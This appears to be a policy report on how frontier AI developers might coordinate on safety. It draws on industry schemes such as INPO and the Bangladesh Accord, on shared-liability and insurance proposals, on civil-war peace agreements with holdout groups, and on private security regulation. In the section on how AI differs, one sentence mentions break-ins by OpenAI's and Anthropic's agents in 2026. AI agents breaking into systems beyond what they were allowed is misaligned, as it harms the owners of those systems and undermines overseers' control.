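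After five years, factories had fixed about 84% of the problems. The International Accord, which succeeded the original agreement, now reports 76,804 inspections at 1,766 factories, 297,126 findings and an average repair rate of 81%. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because inspectors keep adding new findings and the method of calculation changed in January 2026.

Deaths fell too. About 40 workers died in safety-related incidents in garment factories in the five years after Rana Plaza, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour group that supports the Accord. That is about 8 a year, compared with just over 100 a year in the fires of 2006 to 2009. But deadly fires and collapses are irregular, so a few years with fewer deaths are weaker evidence of improved safety than the repairs are.

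It is harder to tell whether the Accord made factories safer than the Alliance did, but the Accord lasted longer. After the Alliance ended, its former members backed a successor called Nirapon. Just Style reported that a workers' rights group criticised Nirapon because it could not require repairs and did not publicly name factories that failed. The Accord's brands and unions renewed their agreement in 2018, 2021 and 2023, but it could not guarantee inspectors access to Bangladesh if the country's courts objected. A Bangladeshi court ordered the Accord's office to close in 2018, and in 2020 a new local body took over its staff and inspections.

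### Why two schemes worked better

Before-and-after figures alone would make all three schemes look successful. The chemical industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period King and Lenox studied, and only a comparison with non-members showed that Responsible Care had probably contributed little. No similar comparison exists for INPO, since every operator joined. The case for INPO and the Accord therefore rests less on overall trends than on specific actions, such as evacuating a dangerous factory or removing executives who had ignored warnings.

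In both, people from outside the company did the checking, and failing had serious consequences. Someone outside the group of companies could also step in: the NRC in nuclear power, and unions and arbitrators in clothing. King later came to much the same view, arguing in the Tuck School article that effective schemes depend on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance. Responsible Care had common rules but none of this support, so in practice it was closer to a set of parallel commitments.

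The Seoul commitments have a similar weakness because each signatory sets its own thresholds. A company with weak safeguards could sign and look much like a careful one. Under the White House Accord, each company finds its own auditor. INPO, by contrast, applies one set of standards to every plant, so a chief executive whose plant gets a grade of 4 cannot blame an unusually strict auditor.

### How AI differs

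No AI accident has yet led the public to treat all developers as one, as Three Mile Island did with nuclear power companies. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 embarrassed both companies but did not have that effect. A developer can still hope to gain customers from a rival's accident. Trout expects a catastrophe to end that hope, because the public would blame the whole industry, and argues that developers should organise before one happens. The history gives little reason to expect that they will, since all three industries waited for a disaster.

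AI developers also compete far more directly than nuclear operators did. King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition between electricity companies, which made it easier to share information and staff. INPO's members promise not to use what they learn from one another for commercial advantage. A Google engineer who spent a week inspecting OpenAI's training systems would almost certainly learn something valuable.

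New developers can also appear abroad. Nobody can open a nuclear plant in the United States without an NRC licence, so INPO's members knew that no newcomer could escape the regulator. An American arrangement for AI would have no such control over a developer in China or the Gulf, even if people everywhere could use its models. The garment schemes reached factories overseas only because the brands were the factories' customers. AI developers are not one another's customers, so they would need some other leverage.

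Developers would need outside checks even if they all wanted only what is best for humanity. If each judges for itself whether a new model is safe to release, the most optimistic one will release first, and it is also the one most likely to be wrong. Trout points out that this danger, known as the *unilateralist's curse*, grows with the number of developers deciding independently. The developers' existing industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, might grow into something like INPO, but Trout thinks it has a very long way to go.

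### Shared liability and insurance

A law could give AI developers a shared financial stake in safety before any accident happens. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if one developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other developers should pay the rest, with riskier companies paying more. For example, if an accident cost $500 billion and the developer responsible could pay only $200 billion, a rival that accounted for 30% of the other companies' combined risk would owe $90 billion of the $300 billion shortfall. Each company would then have a strong reason to watch the others and to share safety techniques it might otherwise keep to itself.

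A developer might take more risks if its rivals will help pay for the harm it causes. Friedman's simplest answer is to make rivals pay only once the responsible company has run out of money. But that could bankrupt a company well placed to limit further harm, so he also considers setting a fixed threshold for rivals' payments, or treating the payments as loans. The scheme also depends on courts finding AI developers liable.

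The nuclear industry's experience suggests that the prospect of sharing a large loss in the distant future is not enough to make companies police one another effectively. In 1975 Congress required all nuclear operators to help cover very large losses from an accident at any plant, but they would pay only after the accident. Trout notes that they did not set up an effective system for policing one another until after Three Mile Island, when they also began paying premiums to their own insurer in advance.

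Trout, whose employer insures AI but did not fund the research, therefore proposes compulsory insurance for the few developers at the frontier. It would cover only catastrophic risks, with a limit of at least about $2 billion. Conversations with insurers suggested that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, but Trout expects them to refuse much more than $500 million. Developers could not insure themselves through their own subsidiaries instead, so they would have a strong incentive to form a mutual, as nuclear operators did. Each developer would have a vote on the mutual's board, and the mutual could require safeguards as a condition of cover. If the developers failed to form one, the government could make insurers provide the cover jointly.

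The main benefit would be the inspections rather than the money. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, or 8,000 times Trout's minimum cover. Insurers also have a poor record with unforeseen dangers, as they discovered after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Three Mile Island's owner already had ordinary liability insurance, which did not prevent the accident. Trout suggests that mutuals do better than investor-owned insurers because their members know the business and put pressure on one another.

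A single insurer for the whole industry could keep safety standards low. Courts often decide whether a company was negligent by comparing its conduct with normal practice in its industry. An insurer that covered every frontier developer could therefore reduce claims by helping the weakest members reach the usual standard while discouraging the others from raising it. Trout's remedy is strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. The insurer would then save money only by preventing harm.

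## Do peace agreements hold when some armed groups stay out?

Civil wars provide evidence of what happens when some parties refuse to join an agreement. The US nuclear industry's safety institute can't provide this evidence because every operator joined. Many civil wars involve several armed groups (organised forces outside the state's military), each able to go on fighting after the others stop, and governments often make peace with them one at a time. Researchers have recorded who signed dozens of these agreements and who was still fighting afterwards, so we can compare partial agreements with complete ones. The results may not apply to companies.

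Some research finds that wars with more parties last longer and that a group outside a deal can wreck it. But a statistical study of partial agreements found no evidence that leaving groups out makes the signatories more likely to break the deal. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from using "peace" to mean both an end to the war and the signatories keeping their agreement.

### More parties, longer wars

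A *veto player* in a civil war is a party that can continue the war alone, so the whole country cannot have peace without its consent. *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (Cunningham, 2006) argues that wars with more veto players last longer because fewer agreements are acceptable to everyone, each party knows less about the others' strength, and shifting alliances make bargaining harder. Parties also have a reason to hold out, since the last to sign may get the best terms.

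Adding parties to a negotiation can make agreement impossible. Suppose a government and an armed group must divide 100 seats in a new parliament. The government would rather fight than accept fewer than 50, and the group would rather fight than accept fewer than 30, which leaves 20 seats to bargain over. If a second group insists on 15, only 5 are left. If a third insists on 10, the minimum demands add up to 105 and no deal is possible, even though the third group demands the fewest seats.

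The fullest test is in Cunningham's *Barriers to Peace in Civil Wars*, which covers more than 200 civil wars since the Second World War. A war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two, according to Cunningham (2011), in *The effects of veto players on conflict severity*. One more veto player can cut the chance that a war ends at any given time by two-thirds, according to a politics blog at the University of Oxford. For example, if a two-party war had a 15% chance of ending each year (an invented figure), it would last a little under seven years on average. Adding a veto player could cut that chance to 5% and lengthen the average to twenty years.

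Outside help also seems to work less well in wars with more than two parties. The same blog covers 27 United Nations peacebuilding efforts, of which 10 of 16 succeeded in two-party wars and 3 of 11 in wars with more parties. The gap is big, but with so few cases, one at least that big would arise by chance about one time in eight.

Some of the link between veto players and long wars may arise because a long war gives armed groups more time to split. These results concern how hard it is to satisfy everybody, not whether a government should sign with the one group that is willing now or wait for the rest.

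### Why enemies cannot trust a deal

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that enemies who both prefer a deal to war can still fight if neither can trust the other to keep the deal later. This is called a *commitment problem*, and it is severe in civil wars.

Between 1940 and 1990, 55% of wars between countries ended in negotiation but only 20% of civil wars did, as Walter (1997) notes in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*. Two countries can keep their armies after making peace, but the parties to a civil war must eventually disband their separate forces and live in one state. Once a group has handed in its weapons, it can neither punish cheating nor survive an attack. Disarming in small steps does not solve this, because some step will eventually leave a group unable to defend itself, and an enemy that means to cheat can wait until then.

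Walter's answer is an outside guarantor, a foreign power or international body that protects the parties while they disarm. Its promise is credible only if it has its own interest in keeping the peace, enough force to punish whoever cheats, and some way to show it means to stay, such as troops on the ground. In Zimbabwe in 1979, the guerrillas signed only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops, including some to the camps where the guerrillas would assemble. Robert Mugabe, one of their leaders, called this "the really vital element", because it stopped government forces from attacking the camps.

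Walter examined 41 civil wars. All six with an outside guarantee ended in a successful settlement, compared with two of the 35 without one. The second figure exaggerates the contrast because, by Walter's figures, 24 of those 35 wars had no formal talks. Two of the other 11 succeeded. Both exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit the theory because the parties had no organised armies of their own to disband, so neither side had to pass through a period of weakness.

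But there are good reasons to doubt that guarantees always work. Walter counted a massive foreign force as a guarantee if it brought peace, which partly builds success into the definition. The strongest guarantees also tended to go to less bloody wars, where peace may have been easier. The six successes include Lebanon's 1976 settlement, though civil war continued there intermittently until 1990, and Sudan's 1972 agreement, which lasted eleven years. The six cases suggest that guarantees help signatories through the dangerous early period, but not that they produce lasting peace.

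### Groups that set out to wreck the peace

Fear does not explain every refusal to stop fighting. Stedman (2000), in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, studies *spoilers*, leaders and parties who think that a peace threatens their power, beliefs or interests and use violence to undermine it. He distinguishes them by what they want:

- A limited spoiler has a specific demand, such as protection for its followers, and may join if others meet it.
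- A greedy spoiler asks for more when fighting is cheap and less when it is costly.
- A total spoiler wants all the power, so no compromise will satisfy it.

An outside guarantee can reassure a group that fights because it is afraid. It won't win over a total spoiler, which Stedman says peacemakers must defeat or marginalize.

A spoiler, meaning a group that uses violence to undermine a peace agreement, can be inside or outside the agreement. In Angola, the rebel movement UNITA signed a peace agreement in 1991, lost the election that followed and went back to war. About 300,000 people died. Getting every party to sign would not have prevented this.

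Rwanda had spoilers both inside and outside its peace agreement. President Juvénal Habyarimana had signed the 1993 Arusha Accords but was not carrying them out, and Hutu extremists outside the agreement were plotting against it. The UN threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers to pressure Habyarimana. The threat worked on him but emboldened the extremists, who in 1994 launched a genocide that killed over 800,000 people in less than three months. Cunningham uses Rwanda's civil war, which had only two main combatants, as an example of how two parties can negotiate early and reach a deal, but the deal did not prevent the genocide.

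Stedman thinks that whether a peace process survives spoilers depends mainly on whether outsiders have a coherent plan for dealing with them. In Mozambique the UN met costly demands from the rebel movement RENAMO, which then disarmed and accepted defeat in an election. In Cambodia the organisers went ahead with elections without the Khmer Rouge, so that staying out would not give it a veto. Stedman calls this the "departing-train" strategy.

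These are case studies, and he presents the findings as provisional. The types are also easier to recognise in hindsight. RENAMO was known as the "Khmer Rouge of Africa", and a peacemaker who took that literally would have mistaken it for a total spoiler. Estimating how often an excluded group brings down an agreement also requires counting ordinary agreements, not just famous disasters.

### Do the signatories keep their word?

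Nilsson (2008) made such a count in *Partial Peace*, starting from the idea that parties look ahead. A government and an armed group that sign a deal know who has not signed, and they usually expect those groups to go on fighting. They take this into account when they decide to sign, so later attacks give them no new reason to abandon the deal. Nilsson allows for surprises but expects signatories, on average, to be as faithful to a partial agreement as to a complete one.

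Nilsson tested this with data on 82 peace agreements in 40 civil conflicts between 1989 and 2004. Nilsson counted peace between a government and an armed group as broken if fighting between them killed at least 25 people in a calendar year, starting with the year after the agreement. Each agreement had two measured outcomes. *Signatory peace* lasts until the government and a group that signed fight each other again. *Overall peace* lasts until the government fights any warring group, whether or not that group signed.

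A peace agreement can hold between the parties that signed it without ending the wider conflict. In 1991 the Colombian government made peace with a group called the EPL, and that peace lasted 13 years. The agreement did not bring peace to the country as a whole, even briefly, because FARC and the ELN fought on.

The table gives Nilsson's main results as ratios. A ratio of 2 means peace breaks down at twice the rate, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

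| Comparison | Outcome | Ratio | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some groups left out, against all included | Overall peace fails | 1.84 | Yes |
| Some groups left out, against all included | Signatory peace fails | 0.75 | No |
| A group that did not sign, against one that did | That group and the government fight | 2.00 | Yes |
| Excluded groups are fighting, against not fighting | A signatory and the government fight | 1.05 | No |

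Leaving groups out of a peace agreement raised the risk of renewed fighting somewhere in the conflict by 84%. If a complete agreement had a 20% chance of breaking down in a given year, a partial one would have about a 34% chance. But Nilsson found no sign that the extra fighting involved the signatories. If anything, they were slightly less likely to return to fighting under partial agreements, perhaps because complete agreements include some groups that signed only under foreign pressure.

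Finding no clear effect doesn't rule out an effect, because the data on signatories contain only about 30 breakdowns. Nilsson's figures imply a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 1.4 for the 0.75 in the table, and roughly 0.4 to 2.7 for the 1.05. Fighting by excluded groups could more than double the signatories' risk, and this study might not detect it. The 84% is also somewhat uncertain, since it is not statistically significant when Nilsson controls for the number of parties in a different way.

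Nilsson also estimates that groups that signed could expect about eight years of peace with the government, and groups that did not sign about two. For partial agreements alone, the estimates are six years and one and a half years. Signing may not have caused all of this difference, because groups that are ready to stop fighting are more likely to sign. The study includes only conflicts with at least one agreement, so it cannot establish whether a partial agreement is better than none.

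### Two kinds of peace

Cunningham and Nilsson can both be right because they study different outcomes. Cunningham studies when a war ends, which requires every veto player to stop fighting, while Nilsson's more hopeful result is about whether the signatories stopped fighting as they promised. If a government makes peace with two of the four groups fighting it, both agreements may hold while the war with the other two continues. According to *Peace for our time*, a study of power-sharing after civil wars, peace between signatories rarely becomes peace for the whole country, because excluded groups fight on, factions break away from groups that signed, and new groups form.

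A partial peace can make some places more dangerous. Colombia's later talks with FARC, which led to a 2016 agreement, left out the ELN, criminal groups that had grown out of paramilitary forces, and FARC members who opposed a deal. Almost 500 local community leaders died in targeted killings between 2011 and 2017, according to LSE's *A violent peace* (2019). After FARC declared a permanent ceasefire in 2014, these killings surged in the areas it had controlled. The state was slow to take FARC's place there, and other armed groups killed community leaders to gain control.

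Nilsson's measures would miss most of this harm because they count deaths in fighting between the government and an armed group, not murders of civilians. FARC's ceasefire left valuable territory open to groups that had made no commitments. The harm depended on rivals being able to move in and the state not doing so, which means that leaving groups out does not make it inevitable.

### Burundi: joining one at a time

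In August 2000, Burundi's government, its political parties and three armed groups signed the Arusha agreement on sharing power between Hutu and Tutsi. Two other groups, CNDD-FDD and Palipehutu-FNL, kept fighting. Nilsson cites Burundi as an example of partial peace because the three armed groups that signed did not return to war.

The armed groups that stayed out of the 2000 Arusha agreement joined the peace process later. CNDD-FDD signed a full ceasefire in 2003 and won the national election in 2005. Palipehutu-FNL signed one in 2006, fought again in 2008 and disarmed in 2009. The later talks built on the Arusha agreement, and much of its power-sharing passed into the 2005 constitution. If the mediators had insisted that every group sign at once, they might have had no agreement in 2000.

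The signatories' good behaviour in Burundi is a weak test of Nilsson's theory. The two holdouts had split from two of the groups that signed and did most of the fighting. The groups that kept to the agreement had little capacity to break it. Outside intervention also contributed, as neighbouring countries pressed the holdouts to negotiate, and South African, African Union and then UN troops protected the peace process.

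CNDD-FDD also gained by holding out. Its 2003 deal gave it 40% of the officers' posts in the new army, and two years later it was running the country. The last holdout disarmed nine years after the Arusha agreement, and people kept dying in the war for much of that time.

### Darfur: one faction signs

In 2006, mediators in Darfur, in western Sudan, were dealing with three main rebel factions. Only Minni Minnawi's faction of the Sudan Liberation Army signed the peace agreement that May. Abdul Wahid al-Nur's faction of the same army and the Justice and Equality Movement both refused. Minnawi became a senior assistant to Sudan's president.

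The war continued. Minnawi's forces clashed with former allies that had not signed. The rebel movements broke into many more factions over the next few years, so later mediators had to satisfy more groups that could block a deal. Minnawi resumed fighting the government at the end of 2010. In Nilsson's terms, overall peace failed at once, and signatory peace failed after about four years.

The missing signatures were only part of the reason for the Darfur agreement's failure. The Sudan Liberation Army had already split before the deal. The government did not disarm its allied militias, the Janjaweed, as it had promised, which gave even the faction that signed a reason to leave. The African Union had only about 7,000 troops in a region roughly the size of France, far too few to guarantee the agreement. With the same government and peacekeepers, an agreement signed by every group might also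 have failed.

Even so, how mediators treated the holdouts probably mattered. In Burundi, they kept negotiating with the holdouts and offered new terms until they joined. In Darfur, the mediators set a deadline and then would not reopen the text, so groups that had rejected it had little reason to expect better terms from more talks.

### Myanmar: the ceasefire and the coup

Only eight armed groups signed Myanmar's Nationwide Ceasefire Agreement in October 2015, and two more joined in 2018. The United Wa State Army, the strongest group in the country, and the Kachin Independence Army stayed out. The authorities refused to let some groups sign, and others then declined out of solidarity.

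For the next five years the signatories mostly kept the peace with the army, despite some clashes. Heavy fighting continued in the north, and from late 2018 a war with the Arakan Army, one of the groups the authorities had kept out, spread through the western state of Rakhine. This pattern is close to what Nilsson's results would predict. But many of the signatories already had their own ceasefires with the government, so the 2015 agreement may have partly formalized an existing peace. Groups that stayed out did not always fight. The United Wa State Army, for example, largely kept to its ceasefire from 1989.

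In February 2021 Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government, and two signatories, the Karen National Union and the Chin National Front, went back to war with the army. The agreement failed because its most powerful party had destroyed the political process that the others had signed up to, and no outside guarantor was there to stop it. No excluded group caused the failure, and Walter's theory explains it better than any theory about groups that did not sign.

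### Promises that armed groups make alone

Armed groups also make promises that do not depend on a peace deal. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, but armed groups cannot join it. Geneva Call, a non-governmental organisation, offers them a similar Deed of Commitment. Groups that sign it promise never to use, make or transfer mines that are set off by their victims, whatever their enemies do. Another deed, on protecting children in war, followed in 2010. By Geneva Call's count, more than 60 groups had signed at least one deed by 2019.

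Each group signs alone, but Geneva Call, an outside organisation, checks whether it complies. Signatories report on their own progress, and Geneva Call compares their reports with information from journalists, governments and local organisations. It can also visit to investigate an accusation, because each group agrees to inspections when it signs. The worst penalty it can impose is to publicise a violation. By early 2012, 38 of the 41 groups that had signed the mine deed had submitted reports, and Geneva Call had visited 29. It had found conclusive evidence of a violation in only one case.

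One investigation took place in Puntland, a self-governing region of Somalia. In November 2006, UN monitors reported that the Puntland authorities, who had signed the deed, had received 180 anti-personnel mines from Ethiopia. The authorities denied it and let Geneva Call's team inspect weapons stores in several military camps. The only banned mines the team found were 48 that Puntland had already declared. This was unusually open for a military force, but the team visited eight months after the accusation, which left plenty of time to use or hide the mines.

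Some of the deed's results are easy to see. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, had destroyed the last of its 20,493 stockpiled mines by January 2019. It is harder to tell whether the deed changed how groups fight. The rebel movement in southern Sudan had already stopped using mines when it signed in 2001, so its good record afterwards is little evidence that the deed changed its behavior.

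In *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues tried to separate the effect of signing from the reasons for signing. They studied pairs of governments and armed groups in countries where Geneva Call worked, up to 2009. In a simple comparison, groups that had signed used mines about as often as groups that had not. But when they modelled the decision to sign together with mine use, they found that signing reduced mine use. Their estimates suggest that the groups most likely to sign were also more inclined to use mines, which makes sense because Geneva Call mostly approaches groups that have used them. Average mine use would therefore be an improvement for such a group.

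For governments, the same method gave the opposite result. Those that had joined the Ottawa Convention used fewer mines, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the model accounted for why they joined. The estimated effect hardly shrank but became less certain.

Neither result is strong evidence on its own, because both depend on a complicated model and about 300 yearly observations. The data also count remote-controlled bombs, which the deed permits, so a group could keep its promise and still be recorded as using mines.

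Gleditsch and colleagues also found that armed groups were more likely to use mines when their government had joined the Convention, so there is no sign that a government's restraint brought restraint from its enemies. Rebels' promises may influence governments, though. Sudan's government joined two years after the southern rebels signed the deed, perhaps because a government looks bad if it refuses a ban that rebels have accepted. But very few governments have followed rebels in this way.

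The evidence on child soldiers is thinner, because these data end before the deed on children existed. Geneva Call reports, in Agenda for Humanity's *Respect and protect civilians and civilian objects in the conduct of hostilities*, that seven Syrian groups signed that deed and that it helped free about 290 children from armed groups in Colombia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Without a comparison with similar groups that did not sign, those releases cannot show how much the deed itself changed.

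## Do lessons from armed groups apply to AI companies?

When a peace agreement leaves some armed groups out, the groups that signed often keep to it while the wider war goes on. If AI developers resemble armed groups, some of them could keep their safety commitments without making the field much safer. But the resemblance is partial. Developers in one country share a government that can enforce promises, and a company that slows down can speed up again, whereas a group that has given up its weapons may not survive a return to war. On the other hand, a careful company can quickly lose customers and staff to its rivals, and no authority has power over both American and Chinese developers.

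### The case for the comparison

Only a few developers work at the frontier, and they distrust one another. Each could gain by promising restraint and then secretly breaking the promise. If AI development caused harm, most of the victims would be outsiders, like the civilians in a civil war. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* describes frontier developers as powerful geopolitical actors in their own right.

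The theory of why wars happen also seems to apply to AI companies. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies it to governments competing over AI. If one country has an 80% chance of winning a war, both would do better if the weaker one handed over about 80% of the expected spoils without a fight. Such deals fail when each side has private information about its strength, or when neither can trust the other to keep its word. AI developers have both problems, since they keep their strongest models secret and can rewrite their safety policies.

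The closest published comparison between AI companies and armed groups is about organised crime. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, likens the leading American companies to the five Mafia families in *The Godfather*. He thinks a government regulator would be as powerless against them as the FBI was against the Mafia sixty or seventy years ago. He proposes a binding agreement among all the companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

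Ferguson asserts this similarity without testing it, and it is weakest on enforcement. The Mafia families could not sue each other because they sold illegal goods, but AI companies can. The American government was also less helpless than the comparison suggests. Ferguson reports that in March 2026 the White House chose to urge Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. Even the Mafia's joint council, the Commission, did not survive the trials of the mid-1980s.

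No published study appears to test whether findings about peace agreements hold for AI developers. Any lesson from armed groups is therefore an inference from two separate literatures, and its reliability depends on how similar AI developers are to armed groups.

| | Armed groups | AI developers | Effect on a developer's separate commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Usually no court that all sides accept | Courts and regulators, within one country | Easier to enforce |
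| Cost of holding back | Possibly members' lives | Market share | Easier to try, but also easier to abandon |
| Control over members | Factions can leave with their weapons | Staff can leave with their knowledge | Easier to carry out, but former staff can found a rival |
| Visibility of a breach | Attacks are hard to hide | Releases are public, but training is not | Hard to check if it covers training |
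| Backers | Foreign governments and local supporters | Investors who expect a return | Harder to keep for long |
| Value of recognition | Legal status and sometimes a share of power | A better reputation | Little reward for making it |

### What courts can enforce

Walter found that groups in a civil war almost always fight to the finish unless an outside power guarantees the peace. AI companies in California already have an outside power above them. If a company violates its published safety framework, the state can seek a penalty. Customers and investors can sue it, and a court can make it hand over internal documents. Rival companies can also put their promises into a contract, as clothing brands did in Bangladesh, although competition law limits what they can agree to.

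A separate commitment can therefore have more force when a company makes it than when an armed group does. But courts can enforce only what the company chose to include in the commitment. A developer that replaces its policy with a weaker one before acting faces little risk of a penalty for breaking the old one. The laws that make developers publish safety frameworks also leave gaps. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, points out that none of these laws specifically covers tests of whether models help with chemical weapons and explosives, which Anthropic has been hiring a specialist to design.

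### What holding back puts at risk

How much trust a party needs before it holds back depends on what it could lose. Suppose it gains G if its rival holds back too and loses L if the rival cheats. If p is the probability that the rival keeps its word, then holding back is worthwhile when pG > (1 − p)L, or

p > L/(G + L).

Suppose every party would gain 10 if both sides kept an agreement (all figures here are invented). An armed group that risks destruction might lose 90 if its enemy cheated, so it would need to be more than 90% confident that its enemy would comply. A company that would lose 10 needs to be more than 50% confident. If it could detect cheating within weeks and return to full speed, it might lose only 2, and would need to be only about 17% confident. These thresholds leave out anything the party could gain by cheating.

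Companies can resume training after a pause more easily than armed groups can rearm after disarming, which is probably the best reason to expect more restraint from companies. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks and then resumed most of it.

A company's ability to resume also makes its restraint less reassuring to others. Once the Polisario Front had destroyed its stockpiled mines, nobody had to trust it not to lay them. A developer that pauses keeps its chips, data and staff, so its rivals know it could restart at any time.

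A company that pauses might not regain its position by resuming, either. If a rival used the pause to build AI systems that speed up its own research, the rival's lead could keep growing after the company restarted. Slowing down would then be more like disarming, and the company would need almost as much trust as an armed group does.

### Customers and staff can move

In Colombia, other armed groups had to move into the territory FARC left, and they killed people to control it. An AI company can win a rival's customers much more easily, because many of them can switch models by changing a subscription or a few lines of code. New developers can also enter the market without using force or, in most places, getting a licence, but they need a great deal of money and computing power, which is why there are still few frontier developers.

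Companies control their members better than most armed groups do. When Darfur's rebel movements split, the factions took their fighters and weapons with them. An engineer who objects to a pause cannot lawfully leave with the company's model weights, and the company keeps its chips.

Researchers who leave an AI company take their knowledge with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left in 2024 and co-founded another developer, Safe Superintelligence. Ferguson puts the number of elite engineers and data scientists in the field in the hundreds, so a few departures can matter a lot. A company's safety commitment doesn't bind the people who leave, so a long pause might drive ambitious researchers to start a developer that has made no commitments.

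Staff can also push a company toward caution. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted more attention to safety, and some researchers would leave a company they thought was reckless. Whether a company loses staff by pausing depends on what its researchers want. The same is not true of customers, because they can seldom tell how carefully a company trained its model.

### What outsiders can see

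Nilsson could detect broken peace agreements by counting battle deaths. A training run that a developer promised not to start causes no deaths to count, and from outside the data centre it may look like any other run. A promise not to release a model is much easier to check, since customers can see what is on sale.

Published test results help only if they cover the right dangers. Developers publish tests of whether their models could help someone cause a pandemic, but Sofi notes that they typically don't give details on whether the same models could assist a chemical attack.

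Companies leave better records than armed groups, including logs, accounts and emails that an auditor can examine and an employee can report. A broken promise about training is harder to notice than an attack, but these records may make it easier to prove once somebody looks.

### Investors and reputation

A foreign government can sometimes make an armed group it supplies stop fighting. AI developers depend on investors, but few investors could stop a company this way, even if they wanted to. The sums involved also make waiting expensive. Ferguson considers a scenario in which four large technology companies spend as much as $9 trillion on AI infrastructure and other investments over five years. To earn a 10% return, they would need $900 billion of profit a year, which he thinks would take about $2.7 trillion of revenue. A company under this pressure can accept a delay of weeks more easily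 than one of years.

Investors could still favour restraint by all developers. Someone who owns shares in several of them gains little when one overtakes another, but would lose heavily if one caused a catastrophe. This investor has more reason to support a common rule than a pause by one company.

Armed groups can gain a lot from recognition. Peace deals in Burundi and Darfur brought them army posts and government jobs. An AI company is already legal and its executives already meet presidents, so a safety pledge brings it little more than a better reputation.

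That reward seems to be weak. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, publishes grades for AI companies' safety practices. Anthropic came first in its latest index with only a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and the institute reported that the largest companies had weakened key commitments as their models became more powerful. Public grading did not prevent this, though the companies might have weakened their commitments further without it.

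### American and Chinese developers have no common enforcer

Courts make promises stronger only within one legal system. An American court has little power to make Alibaba or DeepSeek keep a safety promise about models they train in China, and a Chinese court has no more power over OpenAI. The comparison with armed groups fits much better between American and Chinese companies, because each would have to rely on the other's word or on an outside guarantor. Strict enforcement in one country could make the problem worse if it moved business to developers in the other.

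International bodies can usually exercise power over companies only through governments. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states and a legal verification system, but Sofi points out that it cannot make a company in San Francisco submit its model tests for outside review. The US or Chinese government would have to give it that power, and neither is a neutral guarantor. The Trump administration's stated aim is "global AI dominance", and Anthropic urged American policymakers in May 2026 to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China.

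But the comparison with armed groups is imperfect even for the United States and China. Wars between countries end in negotiation far more often than civil wars do, and Walter argues that this is because countries can keep their armies after making peace. The United States and China would keep their armies too, and under most limits on AI they would also keep their chips and researchers. An agreement between them would therefore be more like peace between countries than peace between armed groups, and easier to reach. It would be harder to reach if either country had to give up computing power that it could not quickly replace.

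The gap between the United States and China also matters. The Soviet Union would not discuss limits on nuclear weapons until it had caught up with the United States. Ferguson thinks China has more reason to negotiate while it is behind, because it is vulnerable to an American attack. He may be right, but the United States then has less reason to give up its lead, and he relies on American self-restraint to close the gap.

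### Private security companies

Private security companies are a useful case between armed groups and AI developers. They supply guards, often armed, for embassies, mines and ships, sometimes in countries where the courts barely function. Like armed groups, they can kill people with little risk of punishment, but they also have owners, customers and competitors, as AI developers do.

After the invasion of Iraq, the occupation authorities gave American contractors immunity from local law. In 2007, guards from one contractor, Blackwater, killed Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross had already started talks on how to control the private military and security industry. In September 2008, 17 states finalised the Montreux Document, which sets out how existing international law applies to companies in this industry during armed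 conflict and recommends good practices to governments.

Swiss FDFA's *Participating States of the Montreux Document* lists 59 supporters as of September 2023. The United States and China were both among the first 17, so rival powers can accept the same text. But this text was easy to accept because it creates no new legal obligations. Even so, Russia, the home of the Wagner Group, has not joined.

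The Montreux Document addresses states rather than companies. According to ICT4Peace's *Defining State Responsibility for PMSCs* (2024), the industry itself asked Switzerland for a way to hold companies directly accountable. The request led to an International Code of Conduct in November 2010, with 70 provisions. It limits when guards may use force or detain people, and bans torture and gender-based violence.

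By 2013, 708 companies had each signed the Code, which made it a set of parallel commitments. It started to become a joint arrangement when a new body, the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), took over monitoring. Governments, companies and civil society groups each have four of the 12 seats on its board. Far fewer companies accepted this oversight. MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt (2019), in *Certifying Private Security Companies*, counted 92 members, 16 of them certified. ICoCA's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) reports 177 member and affiliate companies, 85 of them certified.

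### How certification and complaints work

To become certified, a company first hires an outside firm to audit it against a recognised standard, such as ISO 18788, which covers the management of private security operations. ICoCA then makes its own assessment of the company and continues to monitor it (ICoCA, *Certification*). Companies that are not ready for certification can become affiliates or transitional members. For example, ICoCA (2024) approved the policies of NEC Security Services, a Ugandan company, and gave it until the end of 2026 to get certified.

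A certificate may cover only part of a company's work. The three-year certificate that ICoCA (2025) gave to Triple Canopy, an American company, covers Iraq and Kuwait. An AI developer could likewise have an excellent audit of one model while training another that the auditor never saw.

Auditors also have a conflict of interest, because the companies they audit choose and pay them. In 2018 MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt checked the websites of the 16 certified companies for human rights information that the standards required them to publish. All 16 fell short, including one that met none of the requirements. Two had no complaints procedure that outsiders could find. Some companies were doing worse than in earlier checks, yet ICoCA had never suspended anyone for breaking the Code. Websites cannot show how guards behave, but a company that will not publish a complaints procedure is unlikely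 to be more careful with harder duties. AI developers under the White House Accord also choose their own auditors, so they could have the same problem.

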